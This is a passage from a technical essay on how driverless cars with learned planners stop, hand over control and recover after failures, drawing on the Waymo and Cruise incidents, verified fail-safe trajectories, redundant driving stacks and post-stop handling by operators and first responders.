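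Moving again has its own dangers. A faulty car might swerve into the faster lane and stop there, or a remote operator might lose the connection halfway through the move. Other drivers, who expect the car to stay still, may be confused when it moves. Kröger and Brettin reached their conclusions by reasoning through scenarios, partly in brainstorming sessions with up to eight participants, and they describe the risk levels in their comparison as illustrative. Their work provides a useful list of possible problems but doesn't establish how often they occur.

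Kröger and Brettin suggest that a car might not be allowed to drive automatically where it can't reach an acceptable stop, even if it can handle the driving. The quality of the fallback would then limit the operational design domain. A 3 km bridge without a shoulder might be easy for the planner, but a car that had to leave it at 50 km/h would need up to 216 seconds. The operator could keep its cars off the bridge, or accept that some might have to stop in a traffic lane. Kröger and Brettin discuss private cars and note that if several cars in a fleet stopped at once, they might not all fit on the shoulder.

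### The flooded road

Waymo restricted its cars in this way after one of them, driving empty on 20 April 2026, reached an impassable flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit. According to Waymo's recall filing with NHTSA, the car detected water that it might not be able to cross and slowed down, but drove on. The same could happen on other higher-speed roads, and a car that enters deep water can lose control.

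At 40 mph, a car that brakes at 4 metres per second squared stops in about 40 metres. The filing doesn't give the distance at which the car detected the water, so an outsider can't tell whether a gentle stop was still possible. It also leaves the cause of the defect blank. The software may have treated the water as a weak warning, since many puddles are shallow and a sudden stop on a fast road is dangerous. Slowing down is then a reasonable first response, but the car has to stop if it still can't rule out deep water.

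On the day of the incident, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could operate, using weather-related controls and changes to their maps. Four days later, its safety board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles. The final remedy was still under development on 11 May, according to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026).

The interim remedy reduces how often the cars encounter floodwater, but the filing describes no improvement in how they detect or respond to it. This approach is quick to introduce and doesn't require the software to judge the depth of a flood. But it depends on knowing in advance which roads are likely to flood, so it would be little help with a burst water main on a dry day. It also means passengers can't get a ride on some roads in bad weather.

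### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

The Waymo car kept going when it should probably have stopped. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a Cruise car stopped, then moved off again with a pedestrian underneath it.

Cruise (2024) hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate and filed the firm's report with California's Public Utilities Commission. The report includes a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Koopman (2024) combined the two accounts into a detailed timeline in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*.

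At about 9:29 pm, the pedestrian was crossing against the signal. A human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which was in the next lane and had no passengers. The Cruise car sent a braking command a quarter of a second before it hit her.

| Seconds after the Cruise car hit her | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The car is travelling at 18.6 mph (30 km/h), and its software wrongly identifies a side impact |
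| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over the pedestrian |
| 1.78 | The car comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over, dragging her along |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect and see that the car is already pulling over |
| 5.8 | The software registers a slipping wheel and starts to slow the car |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good |

The car dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h). She survived with injuries, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*.

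According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the car pulled over because its software misclassified the collision as a side impact. After a collision, the software either pulled the car out of traffic or kept it where it was, depending on factors such as who was involved, where the impact occurred and how severe it seemed. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and developed an update that would have kept the car stationary.

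The car had other evidence that a person was involved. It had tracked the pedestrian before the crash, and one of its cameras showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected her legs but didn't classify or track them. The car stopped early because the wheel slipped against her body and the software treated the slip as a fault in the car's motion. Otherwise, it might have dragged her up to 100 feet (30 metres).

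Koopman argues that the car should have waited for remote staff before moving. They connected within five seconds of the car stopping, but it had begun to pull over after a twentieth of a second. On a street with a 25 mph limit, waiting 30 seconds in the lane would have added little risk compared with moving when there was even a small chance that someone was under the car. Pulling over would also have achieved little, because the car was already in the lane next to the kerb. A mapping error contributed to the decision to move.

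Koopman suggests that public criticism of robotaxis blocking the streets may have encouraged designers to make the cars clear the lane quickly. If so, a rule meant to keep traffic moving made this crash worse. But requiring every car to stay put after any collision would also be dangerous, for example after a light bump in the fast lane of a motorway.

Cruise estimated that the same fault could lead to another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet that drove 4 million miles a week, slightly less than Waymo's fleet in early 2026, would have one every 2.5 to 25 weeks. The estimate relied on past driving data and simulation, and a single crash is too little evidence to check it.

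Cruise commissioned both reports, and parts of Exponent's are redacted. Koopman therefore recommends assuming that the reports present the company as favourably as possible. Even so, Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

### Is stopping harder than raising the alarm?

No single way of stopping is safe in every situation. A monitor can raise the same alarm on any road, but the right response might be for the car to stop in its lane, pull onto the shoulder or keep moving. Cruise's pullover would have been sensible after many side impacts, but it was disastrous because a person was under the car.

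A second reason is that the manoeuvre is itself a driving task. The fallback has to produce a good plan, often in the scene where the planner failed, which is harder than recognising a bad plan, as a monitor does. Tsai and Hariri's simulation supports this, because most of the failed runs they examined failed despite a warning.

Engineers can test a monitor on recorded drives because its alarm has no effect on traffic until the car acts on it. They can't test a stop in the same way, because other road users react to the manoeuvre, and the driver behind in a recording won't brake when the simulated car does. They need a model of how people respond, and that model may be wrong.

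The main objection is that even a perfect manoeuvre is useless if no alarm triggers it. Let d be the share of dangerous planner errors that raise an alarm in time, and f the share of those in which the fallback prevents the harm. The system prevents d × f of the harmful outcomes. If d is 50% and f is 90%, it prevents 45%. Making the manoeuvre perfect would raise this only to 50%, while raising d to 90% would bring it to 81%. If d were 90% and f were 50%, improving the manoeuvre would prevent more harm than improving the alarm.

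Current monitors for learned planners miss many failures. Even when allowed one false alarm every two minutes, RiskMonitor-G caught at most about half of the dangerous episodes. Choosing a better stopping place would not help in the episodes it missed, or with silent failures such as a planner mistaking a closed lane for an open one.

The Waymo and Cruise incidents don't settle the matter, because each involved both kinds of failure. Waymo's car detected the water but not whether it could get through, and Cruise's car detected a collision but misjudged what it had hit. Both cars needed to detect more after the first warning to choose the right manoeuvre. The fallback is therefore hard in large part because of the same perception problem that makes monitoring hard.

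ISO's choice of what to standardise partly supports each side. It left failure detection out of ISO 23793-1 because so many situations can trigger a manoeuvre and the industry doesn't agree on how to classify them. That suggests simple stops are easier to specify than the reasons for making them. But the finished requirements cover only the two simplest stops, both of which can leave a car in a live traffic lane.

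Whether stopping is harder than detecting the failure probably depends on what has failed. When a part breaks, stopping is usually harder. Kodiak says its software continuously checks more than 1,000 safety-critical components, and a cut cable is much easier to detect than a misread scene. When a learned planner makes a mistake while every part is working, there is little evidence that stopping is harder, and the monitors' results suggest that detection works no better than stopping.

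Engineers can partly make up for that weakness by making the stop safer. As in the earlier example, a safer place to stop justifies acting on weaker warnings, so the car catches more of the planner's errors. This doesn't help with errors that leave the monitor's score unchanged, because a lower threshold would catch them no more often than it would stop the car on a clear road.

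## What drives the car once the planner is not trusted

Something has to steer and brake the car until it stops, and the learned planner is often the most capable driving software on board, even when it is the component in doubt. For example, a planner that has misread a row of cones may still be the only software in the car that can merge across two busy lanes to reach the shoulder. If engineers take control away from the planner, they usually have to give it to a simpler system just when the driving has become difficult.

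They have five main options, which differ in what must still work after the switch.

| What drives | What must still work | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| A stored emergency trajectory | Steering, brakes, an estimate of the car's position and a computer that follows the path | A stop that software planned a moment earlier |
| A brake setting chosen in advance | The brakes | A stop at a fixed braking pressure, without sensing |
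| A simpler rule-based planner | Also perception, and usually a map | Following the lane, keeping a distance, stopping |
| A full second stack | Its own sensors and computers, and an arbiter that chooses between the stacks | Ordinary driving |
| The learned planner after a correction | Nearly everything, including the network in doubt | Whatever the planner can normally do |

Fallbacks that depend on fewer working parts of the car can handle fewer situations. A preset braking manoeuvre works after almost any failure but can't steer round a parked van. A second driving stack could finish the trip, but it may fail for the same reason as the planner.

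### A verified stop, renewed every cycle

A car doesn't have to plan during an emergency if it always has a finished plan for stopping. Magdici and Althoff, in *Fail-Safe Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, described a planner that maintains such an emergency manoeuvre. Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, developed the idea into a check that works with any planner, including a learned one. Their software goes through these steps in every planning cycle:

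1. The planner proposes a trajectory based on what other road users will most likely do.
2. The software calculates every place that each road user could legally reach over the next few seconds.
3. It finds the last point on the proposed trajectory from which the car could still avoid all those places by braking or swerving.
4. From that point, it plans a fail-safe trajectory, which ends in a state where the car can stay safe indefinitely, such as a standstill in a suitable place.
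5. If steps 3 and 4 succeed, the new plan replaces the old one. If either fails, the car continues with the last verified plan, including its stop.

Let I be the part of the proposed trajectory before the last safe exit, and F the fail-safe trajectory after it. The verified plan V then changes from one cycle to the next by the rule

$$V_{k+1}=\begin{cases}(I_{k+1},\,F_{k+1}) & \text{if both parts pass the check}\\ V_k & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

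The car starts at a standstill, which is safe. In each cycle after that, it either gets a new verified plan or keeps the old one. It therefore always has a safe plan to follow, as long as the predictions hold.

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) and a pedestrian is standing at the kerb 30 metres ahead. The pedestrian might step out, so only the first 30 metres are certain to stay free. The planner proposes a new plan every half second. In each plan, the car continues at the same speed for one second and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, stopping after another 12.5 metres.

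| Time (s) | Car's position (m) | Where the new plan would stop (m) | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 22.5 | The plan passes and the software stores it |
| 0.5 | 5 | 27.5 | The plan passes and replaces the earlier one |
| 1.0 | 10 | 32.5 | The plan fails, so the car keeps the plan from 0.5 s |
| 1.5 | 15 | 37.5 | The plan fails, and the car starts braking under the stored plan |
| 4.0 | 27.5 | | The car stands still, 2.5 metres short of the danger |

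The car needs no new plan after 0.5 seconds, so it would stop in the same place even if the planner produced nonsense from then on. If the pedestrian walked away after two seconds, a new plan would pass and the car would resume normal driving.

### What the stored stop assumes about other road users

The guarantee depends on step 2. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, which Pek also worked on, calls this guarantee "legal safety". The technique keeps the car from causing an accident whatever others do within the traffic rules, but others may still hit the car. Pek and Althoff leave out vehicles behind the car in its own lane, because the law requires them to keep a safe distance. A stop can therefore pass the check even when the driver behind is too close to react.

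The settings also matter. In their driving experiments, Pek and Althoff assumed that pedestrians move at no more than 2 metres per second, which a running child easily exceeds, and that the sensors detect every obstacle as soon as it comes into view. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) extends the method to road users whom the sensors can't yet detect. It also explains that a gentler stop is more comfortable but takes longer, so more can get in the car's way and the car has to fall back on the stop more often. The evaluation used a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared as a compromise.

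Pek and Althoff carried out 127 driving experiments with a BMW 7 Series. For one experiment, they wrote a deliberately bad planner that set random target speeds and weaved from side to side. It accelerated the BMW to about 10 metres per second towards a foam car without reacting to it, and the stored trajectory stopped the BMW just in front of the foam car. A learned planner would probably give a similar result, because the check doesn't depend on how the planner works.

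Another test measured how often the method would intervene in dense traffic. A human drove a 17 km route near Munich four times, and the software checked the recordings afterwards. In the drive with the most interventions, 101 of 6,157 checks failed, or 1.64%. Of these, 47 were justified, mostly because the human was following too closely. The other 54 were false alarms, 33 of them because the software lacked some right-of-way rules. The longest false alarm lasted 1.75 seconds, or about eight checks, and would have slowed the car by 30%. The 54 failed checks therefore represent at least six separate slowdowns in a drive of about 23 minutes. Passengers might not mind that many, but the operator of a real service would want fewer.

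The method can handle almost any bad plan from a learned planner, but it depends on an accurate scene description. If the perception system marks a closed lane as open, the stored stop may pass every check and still bring the car to a halt among the people working there.

### Stopping after the electronics fail

A stored trajectory still needs a computer to follow it. Backup computers help, but lightning or an electromagnetic attack could disable all of them at once. Beyerer, Doll and colleagues therefore built a braking system that needs no electricity after the failure (*General Fail-Safe Emergency Stopping for Highly Automated Vehicles*).

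While the car is working, a small computer adjusts a hydraulic valve about four times a second to preset the braking pressure that would be safest if all the electronics failed in the next moment. A regular electronic signal keeps a second valve shut. If the signal stops, this valve opens and applies the preset pressure to the brakes until the car stops. The design relies on a light lock to hold the steering wheel at its current angle so that the car follows a predictable arc, but the researchers had not yet built the lock.

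Setting the pressure in advance lets the car brake gently on a motorway with traffic close behind and hard when it is about to cross an oncoming lane. But the valve takes about 50 of the 250 milliseconds between adjustments to move, so a failure in an interval when the setting changes has about a one-in-five chance of stopping the valve between two settings. Near a railway crossing, one setting might stop the car before the tracks and the next beyond them, while a setting in between would stop it on the tracks. Beyerer and colleagues added a switch that selects full braking while the valve moves through a dangerous range.

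The brakes were tested on closed roads, with anti-lock braking and stability control switched off because these would also have failed. In 70 stops from about 30, 50 and 70 km/h, the stopping distance at any one setting varied by less than 6 metres. In 36 other tests, a driver held the steering wheel straight, and the car's sideways position after 90 metres had a standard deviation of just under a metre. A 1.8-metre-wide car centred in a 3.5-metre lane has 0.85 metres to spare on each side, so perhaps a third of 90-metre stops would cross a line.

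The stop uses no sensors after the failure, but the setting comes from the regular planning software's predictions and will be wrong if they are. The trigger responds only when the electronics stop working. A planner that drives into a closed lane with high confidence still sends the signal, so the brake never engages.

### A second stack and an arbiter

A rule-based replacement such as those in SafetyNet and Argus can respond to traffic as it changes, but it still needs a correct list of road users. A full second stack could do much more, and several companies describe designs that move toward one. The descriptions below are the companies' own claims.

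NVIDIA, for example, pairs an end-to-end stack with a classical safety stack that can take over. The value of this design depends on which faults the classical stack can detect and how well it drives after taking over, and having two stacks does not guarantee either.

Kodiak's design is closer to using a stored trajectory. According to Duvallet, the planner produces both a normal and a fallback trajectory, and a controller on a separate safety computer switches to the fallback when it detects a fault. Each truck is to have two of these safety computers. This arrangement should handle a cut cable or a failed main computer. But the same planner produces both trajectories, so if its interpretation of the scene is wrong, both may be wrong.

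Mobileye uses three systems, which it calls Primary, Guardian and Fallback. The Guardian checks whether the Primary's path is valid. If it is, the car follows that path, and otherwise it follows the Fallback's. A simple majority vote doesn't work for paths. If one system steers left round an obstacle, another steers right and a third brakes, there is no majority, and the average of the two steering paths leads into the obstacle.

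Suppose each system is wrong with probability ε and their errors are independent. The car gets a wrong answer if the Guardian approves a wrong Primary, or if the Guardian rejects the Primary, rightly or wrongly, and the Fallback is also wrong. The total probability is

$$\varepsilon^2+\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\varepsilon+(1-\varepsilon)\varepsilon\cdot\varepsilon=3\varepsilon^2-2\varepsilon^3$$

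which is the same as for a majority vote among three systems. If each is wrong once in 1,000 decisions, the car gets a wrong answer about three times in a million.

### When both stacks fail together

Errors with a shared cause limit the benefit, as they do with a planner and its checker. If 5% of each system's errors have a cause that affects all three systems, the car gets a wrong answer about 53 times in a million instead of three.

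Mobileye tries to reduce shared causes of failure by separating the sensors. In *True Redundancy*, it claims "multiple, truly redundant world models", meaning that each subsystem builds its own description of the surroundings. Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond” / Amnon Shashua @ CES 2025* reports that the company presented its three-part method there as a way to ensure that any failure involves at least two subsystems.

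Mobileye's *AV Safety Demands True Redundancy* also claims that developers can validate two independent subsystems with tens of thousands of hours of data instead of millions. Mobileye's reasoning is that the probabilities of independent failures multiply, so if each subsystem fails in one hour out of 10,000, both would fail together in one hour out of 100 million.

However, a test of that length can't confirm that the failures are independent. A shared cause that disabled both subsystems once in a million hours would probably not appear in 50,000 hours of data, yet it would make joint failures about 100 times as common as the calculation predicts. Engineers therefore need other evidence of independence, for example from a search for anything the subsystems share.

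Some of the parts the stacks share are physical, such as a power supply, a clock or a mounting bracket. Heavy rain can affect cameras and lidar at the same time. The stacks may also use the same map or have the same gaps in their training data, as a planner and its checker can. Using rules in one stack and a neural network in the other removes only some of the errors they have in common.

### Correcting the planner while it drives

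*Centaur* (Sima, Chitta and colleagues, 2025) keeps the learned planner in control and adjusts its weights during the drive. The paper objects that fallback layers take a lot of expert work, don't improve with more driving data and hold back a good planner.

Centaur works with planners that score a fixed set of trajectories. The main one in the experiments, Hydra-MDP, scores 8,192. The software takes a sample of these, sorts them into five directions from sharp left to sharp right and adds up the scores in each. If p_a is the share of the total score that goes to direction a, the planner's uncertainty is

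$$H=-\sum_{a=1}^{5}p_a\ln p_a$$

Sima and colleagues call this cluster entropy. It is 1.61 if all five directions have equal shares, and 0.78 if one has 80% and the others have 5% each. Centaur calculates a small change to the network's weights that would reduce this entropy, averages that change over the last four camera frames and applies it before the next plan. A separate processor can do the calculation, so planning takes hardly any longer.

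In one roundabout, Hydra-MDP gave its top score to a path slightly to the left, although most paths like it scored badly. After the adjustment, it chose a path slightly to the right and avoided a collision.

On NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores four-second plans for recorded scenes, Centaur reached 92.6%, compared with 90.3% for the unmodified planner and 94.8% for human drivers. A fallback layer that replaced uncertain plans with the nearest of 20 trajectories that usually score well reached only 65.3%. It raised the score for avoiding at-fault collisions from 98.4% to 99.7%, but cut progress from 86.5% to 10.4%. Because this fallback left the car almost stationary across the whole benchmark, it is a weak baseline, and its result is little evidence about a stored stop that the car rarely uses.

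Lower uncertainty also doesn't mean a better decision. The adjustment helped in the roundabout because most of the scores already favoured the right direction. If most of them favoured a closed lane, the same adjustment would make the planner more likely to enter it. It would also weaken the warning to a human driver, which Sima and colleagues suggest basing on cluster entropy. Engineers would at least have to check the entropy before each adjustment, and would also have to show that a network whose weights change on the road remains as safe as the version they tested.

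### Recovery manoeuvres with braking as the last resort

*AutoAgent0* (October 2026) describes a system that lets the learned planner drive as long as its plans pass a rule-based check. The check uses a separate detector's description of the scene, and the system looks for disagreements between camera and lidar to correct missed or false detections.

If every plan fails, a vision-language model receives the camera images, the reasons for the rejection and a menu drawn from 15 manoeuvres, such as waiting, creeping forward, reversing and passing an obstacle on one side. The model picks a manoeuvre, and ordinary software generates versions of it with different distances and speeds and checks each one. If none passes, the model receives the reasons and tries again, with at most three attempts in the main tests. If every attempt fails, the car brakes. This braking doesn't have to pass the check,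 so it isn't guaranteed to be safe.

The researchers tested the system on Fail2Drive, a set of simulated routes with unusual hazards. They added the system's parts one at a time to SparseDriveV2, a learned planner, and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 as the vision-language model.

| Set-up | Successful routes (%) | Collisions per 100 routes |
|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 63.4 | 44.5 |
| With the check, braking if no plan passes | 60.0 | 9.5 |
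| Also with corrected scene data | 74.0 | 5.0 |
| Also with recovery manoeuvres | 83.4 | 14.5 |
| Full system with exact data from the simulator | 90.3 | 11.0 |

The check and braking prevented most of the collisions but left many cars stuck. For every 100 routes, the recovery manoeuvres added about nine successes but also nine or ten collisions. A car that stays stuck behind an obstacle fails its route without hitting anything, so on a real road, about one extra crash per rescued trip would be unacceptable unless the crashes were trivial.

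The full system helped weak planners most. It raised UniAD's success rate from 32% to 69%, while BridgeDrive, the strongest of the three planners, improved only from 85% to 90.3%. Part of the gain may come from better detection, because the researchers trained extra modules to detect pedestrians and stationary obstacles.

Slow responses are the biggest barrier to using the system on a road. Opus 5 typically took 4.7 seconds to answer a recovery request, during which the simulator was paused. A real car at 50 km/h would travel 65 metres in that time. *AutoAgent0* acknowledges that a real car would need separate safety control during the wait. The method therefore suits a car that has already stopped behind an obstacle better than one approaching it at speed.

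### Choosing and switching between controllers

A fallback helps only if the arbiter selects it. *AutoAgent0* compares its system with simpler safety layers that could replace a plan only with a higher-scoring one. In one simulated run, animals were crossing the road and a safe-distance rule called for braking. The planner's trajectory had the higher score, so the car kept following it, and later braking didn't prevent a collision.

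Scores that reward progress put stopping at a disadvantage. In NAVSIM's formula, progress makes up five-twelfths of the score for a plan without collisions, so a car that stays still can get at most 58%. A predicted collision should outweigh the lost progress, which suggests that the scoring in the run with the animals also underestimated the danger. Engineers can avoid the problem by first rejecting unsafe plans and then comparing progress only among the rest.

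*Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) builds such a condition into the arbiter. Each driving behaviour supplies both a planned trajectory and a fail-safe one, and a verifier checks the fail-safe trajectory against the worst that other road users might do. If the arbiter then picks a poor behaviour, the car still has a fail-safe trajectory to follow.

An abrupt switch can be dangerous even if the right controller takes over. Suppose the second stack places the car half a metre further left than the planner does. Correcting this offset within one second takes a sideways acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, but correcting it within half a second takes 8, which is close to the tyres' limit. The new controller should therefore start from the car's actual position, speed and steering angle. Pek and Althoff's stopping manoeuvre starts at a point on the planned trajectory that the car is about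 to reach, so it has little to correct. They also limit how quickly the acceleration can change, so going from accelerating at 2 metres per second squared to braking at 4 takes 0.6 seconds. The check has to allow for the 8 metres that a car at 50 km/h travels in that time.

Switching rapidly between the planner and a second driving stack can cause a crash even when both plans are safe. If the planner steers left around a parked van, the second stack steers right, and control changes every half second, the car may drive straight at the van. Switching between a planner and a verified stop is less dangerous because every accepted plan includes a safe way to stop. But repeated braking and accelerating can still confuse the driver behind.

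On the Fail2Drive routes, the recovery trigger fired 54 times per kilometre when the car could only brake, and 20 times when it could use recovery manoeuvres. The stricter threshold for returning control described earlier reduces this switching between the planner and the recovery system. The system in *AutoAgent0* also commits to a manoeuvre once it has begun, so that a car reversing to make room doesn't restart the manoeuvre at every step. Separate checks can interrupt the manoeuvre if they detect a new hazard, such as someone walking behind the car.

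## After the stop: moving off, clearing the road and learning from the event

A stopped car can still be dangerous. Another vehicle may hit it, an ambulance may get stuck behind it, and its passengers may have to either stay in a traffic lane or walk across one. The operator must warn approaching traffic, look after the passengers and find out whether the cause of the stop has passed. The operator must then either let the car move off or send someone to fetch it.

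### Warning approaching traffic

A car can switch on its own hazard lights. A human truck driver who stops on a US highway also has to put out warning devices such as reflective triangles, and a driverless truck has nobody to do that. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which regulates trucking, has therefore granted an exemption that lets Level 4 trucks use cab-mounted warning beacons when they stop on a highway shoulder, according to Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026).

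A beacon can start flashing at once, and nobody has to walk along the shoulder to set it up, but a triangle 30 metres behind the truck gives a driver approaching at 100 km/h about one extra second of warning, and more if a bend hides the truck. Todd Spencer, president of the truckers' association that publishes Land Line, said that relaxing safety standards for the industry "should alarm all highway users". The Truck Safety Coalition called the exemption a "hall pass". Neither objection shows whether drivers react earlier to a beacon or to triangles, but researchers could test this. As Land Line describes it, the exemption doesn't cover a truck that stops in a traffic lane, where a warning matters most.

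### Looking after the passengers

According to Waymo's filing on the December blackout, the company tells riders to stay seated with their belts fastened if the car can't continue, but they may get out if they think it best. When the software detects an interruption, support staff contact the riders, who can also ask for help through the car's screen or the app. In August 2026, the California Public Utilities Commission approved an updated version of Waymo's passenger safety plan (*Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026).

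Staying seated is reasonable advice in slow city traffic, but on a fast road it can be as dangerous to stay in the car as to get out. On 31 March 2026, more than 100 of the Chinese company Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped on the streets of Wuhan. Gioino (2026) reports that some were on overpasses and elevated roads. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 pm and went out with company staff, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). GDN Online reports that the doors could open, but some passengers were afraid to step out into heavy traffic and called the police. It also cites local media reports that some were inside for nearly two hours.

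The police blamed a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). They didn't identify what failed, so the case is evidence about stranded cars but not about learned planners. China responded by suspending new licences for Level 4 vehicles and telling local governments to tighten their safety reviews, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026).

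### Deciding whether to move off

Sometimes the problem goes away by itself. Waymo (2024) points out that the surroundings can change while a car waits for a remote answer, and that this may resolve the situation. The longer the car stands still, however, the less likely that becomes. Suppose a share s of stops have a lasting cause, and the others clear after μ seconds on average, with the same chance of clearing in every second. If the car is still standing after t seconds, the probability that the cause is a lasting one is

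$$P=\frac{s}{s+(1-s)\,e^{-t/\mu}}$$

If s is 5% and μ is 30 seconds (both invented), P is about 13% after half a minute, 28% after one minute and 74% after two. A company that sent a crew after one minute would waste 72% of the trips. Waiting two minutes would reduce that to 26%, but each stuck car would block the road for another minute before help set out. The formula works poorly at a level crossing, where a normal wait can last several minutes.

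A long wait is a reason to ask for help, but does not by itself justify driving on. In *TakeAD*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a planner that tended to stay still after a stop, a known weakness of planners that imitate human driving. They added a rule that applied 70% throttle for one second if the car had stood still for 2.5 seconds with no vehicle ahead. They tested the rule on 220 routes in the CARLA simulator.

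| | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Routes that ran out of time (%) | 28.8 | 14.3 |
| Average share of the route completed (%) | 76.7 | 91.3 |
| Infraction score (higher is better) | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Routes completed on time without a violation (%) | 25.6 | 25.4 |

The rule got the cars further along their routes, but they committed more violations, and the share of fully successful routes did not improve. As described, the rule would also trigger for the first car in the queue at a red light. A safer rule would require evidence that the reason for the stop has gone.

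Waymo is relaxing a different restart condition, confirmation from a remote agent. One of its attorneys, Allison Drutchas, told an NHTSA forum that in some areas or at some times a car should proceed even without an answer, according to Axios' *Robotaxi operators learn from stumbles* (2026). This is reasonable at a dark traffic signal, where the car can treat the junction as a four-way stop, but a car beside a school bus that may be loading children should stay stopped until it gets an answer. Engineers therefore have to decide for each type of question whether an unanswered car should proceed or wait.

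Waiting can also be worse than moving, depending on where the car has stopped. The Machine Record's *A driverless Waymo robotaxi stopped on San Diego trolley tracks*, an entry in an online incident registry, describes a car stuck at a rail crossing in November 2026. With the gates down and a train approaching, the car reversed through the gate arm to clear the tracks, and no collision with the train was reported. A rule that kept every car still until a human approved movement would have prevented the Cruise car from dragging a pedestrian, but it could have left this car in front of the train.

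### Sending a crew

If the car can't move off safely, someone has to go to it. According to a Waymo help page, the company's roadside team reaches an interrupted ride within a few minutes and drives the passenger to the destination. Waymo also pays outside contractors. Jalopnik's *Waymo's Driverless Robotaxis Still Need A Lot Of Human Assistance*, which draws on the Washington Post, reports fees of $20 for closing a door left open by a rider and $60 to $80 for a tow. The cars have all-wheel drive, so they have to be towed on a flatbed truck, which usually costs more than Waymo's fee. One tow operator said that finding a car could take between ten minutes and an hour because Waymo doesn't share the car's exact location.

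Such delays affect the choice of stopping place. In the earlier motorway example, there was much less reason to drive on to the shoulder if help was expected within two minutes than if the expected wait was half an hour. A company that plans for help to arrive in a few minutes, when it takes an hour, may therefore have programmed its cars to stop in the wrong place.

Heavy traffic can delay the crew as well as the car. After San Francisco's fireworks on 4 July 2026, crowds and road closures trapped about a dozen Waymo cars, some for so long that their batteries ran out. The roadside crew cleared some, and tow trucks took others, according to SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars*. *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road* (Small, 2026) cites a New York Times report that some people were stuck behind Waymo cars for more than three hours. A stopped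 car still uses power for its computers and sensors, so the operator has to act while the car has enough charge to drive away.

A mass stall is even harder to clear, because a company normally needs only enough crews for isolated cases. Ten crews, each taking 20 minutes per car, would need three hours and 20 minutes to clear 100 cars. In Wuhan, police and transport officials had to help.

### When police and firefighters move the car

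In August 2025, a fire near Redwood City, California, closed part of Interstate 280, and the highway patrol told drivers to leave by driving against the normal direction of traffic. A Waymo car could not do this, even with remote assistance. Waymo called 911 and asked officers to drive the car away, according to Libero's *I robotaxi Waymo si bloccano, intervengono le forze dell'ordine*, which summarises a TechCrunch investigation. Blasting News (2026) reports that an officer drove it to a car park about 30 minutes after the call.

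The case would be difficult for almost any of the designs described so far. Human drivers rarely drive the wrong way on a freeway, so a planner that learns from recordings has few examples to copy. A rule-based checker should normally reject a wrong-way path. Stopping may have been the best response available to the car's software, but it blocked an evacuation route.

TechCrunch found at least six cases, some at crime scenes, in which police or firefighters had to move a Waymo car by hand. On 1 March 2026, a stationary Waymo car in Austin blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting, and the ambulance had to reverse and take another route, according to Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos*.

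A day later, San Francisco's supervisors held a hearing on the December blackout. Mary Ellen Carroll, who directs the city's Department of Emergency Management, testified that emergency workers were becoming "a default roadside assistance for these vehicles". She said police had to help clear Waymo cars from at least four junctions during the blackout by calling the company or a tow truck, or by moving the cars themselves.

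SFCTA counts at least 63 manual retrievals that day, which agrees with Waymo's figure of just under 4% of 1,593 long stops. SFCTA's figure of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis probably counts stops, not cars, because only 829 cars were in the affected area. First responders handled at least two of the retrievals, but that count understates the burden on them because it leaves out the time officers spent directing traffic around the cars or waiting on the phone. The length of time that disabled cars blocked traffic would be a better measure of the harm, but Waymo declined to give it at the hearing.

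Waymo agreed that emergency workers move its cars too often. A spokesperson said first responders had asked for a way to disengage the system and drive the cars, and that Waymo did "not seek to make it the default". The company prefers its cars to leave the lane by themselves when they can. It also pointed to its online training for 1,000 first responders in San Francisco. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood objected that better training still leaves the work to the city.

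According to SFCTA, San Francisco officials expect Waymo to follow the emergency-scene rules in Assembly Bill 1777, a California law that covers geofences and communication with first responders. Officials can use a geofence, a boundary on a digital map, to keep cars out of an area. This should help while the cars can still drive, but not once a car is stuck inside the boundary, so officers also need a hotline that someone answers and a quick way to take manual control.

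Differences between companies make access harder. Police officials in Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco told the Police Executive Research Forum that companies' vehicles and operating procedures vary, so an officer at a crash may first have to work out which procedure applies. In July 2026 Kevin Mullin, a member of Congress from California, announced a federal bill that would hold companies accountable for their hotlines and for training first responders, according to KQED's *‘Waymo’ Coordination Needed*.

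### Training the planner on takeovers

Takeovers can also help prevent the next stop. The DAgger (dataset aggregation) method counters covariate shift, the drift into situations missing from the expert's recordings. The planner drives, and an expert shows the right action in the situations it reaches. Engineers then add these examples to the training data and retrain the planner.

Liu and colleagues built TakeAD on this idea. A rule-based expert with exact information from the simulator ran alongside the planner. It took control for two seconds if it predicted a collision or if its steering differed from the planner's by more than a set limit. The planner first learned to imitate the expert's actions during these takeovers. It then went through a second kind of training, preference optimisation, which penalises it for ranking its own choice above the expert's:

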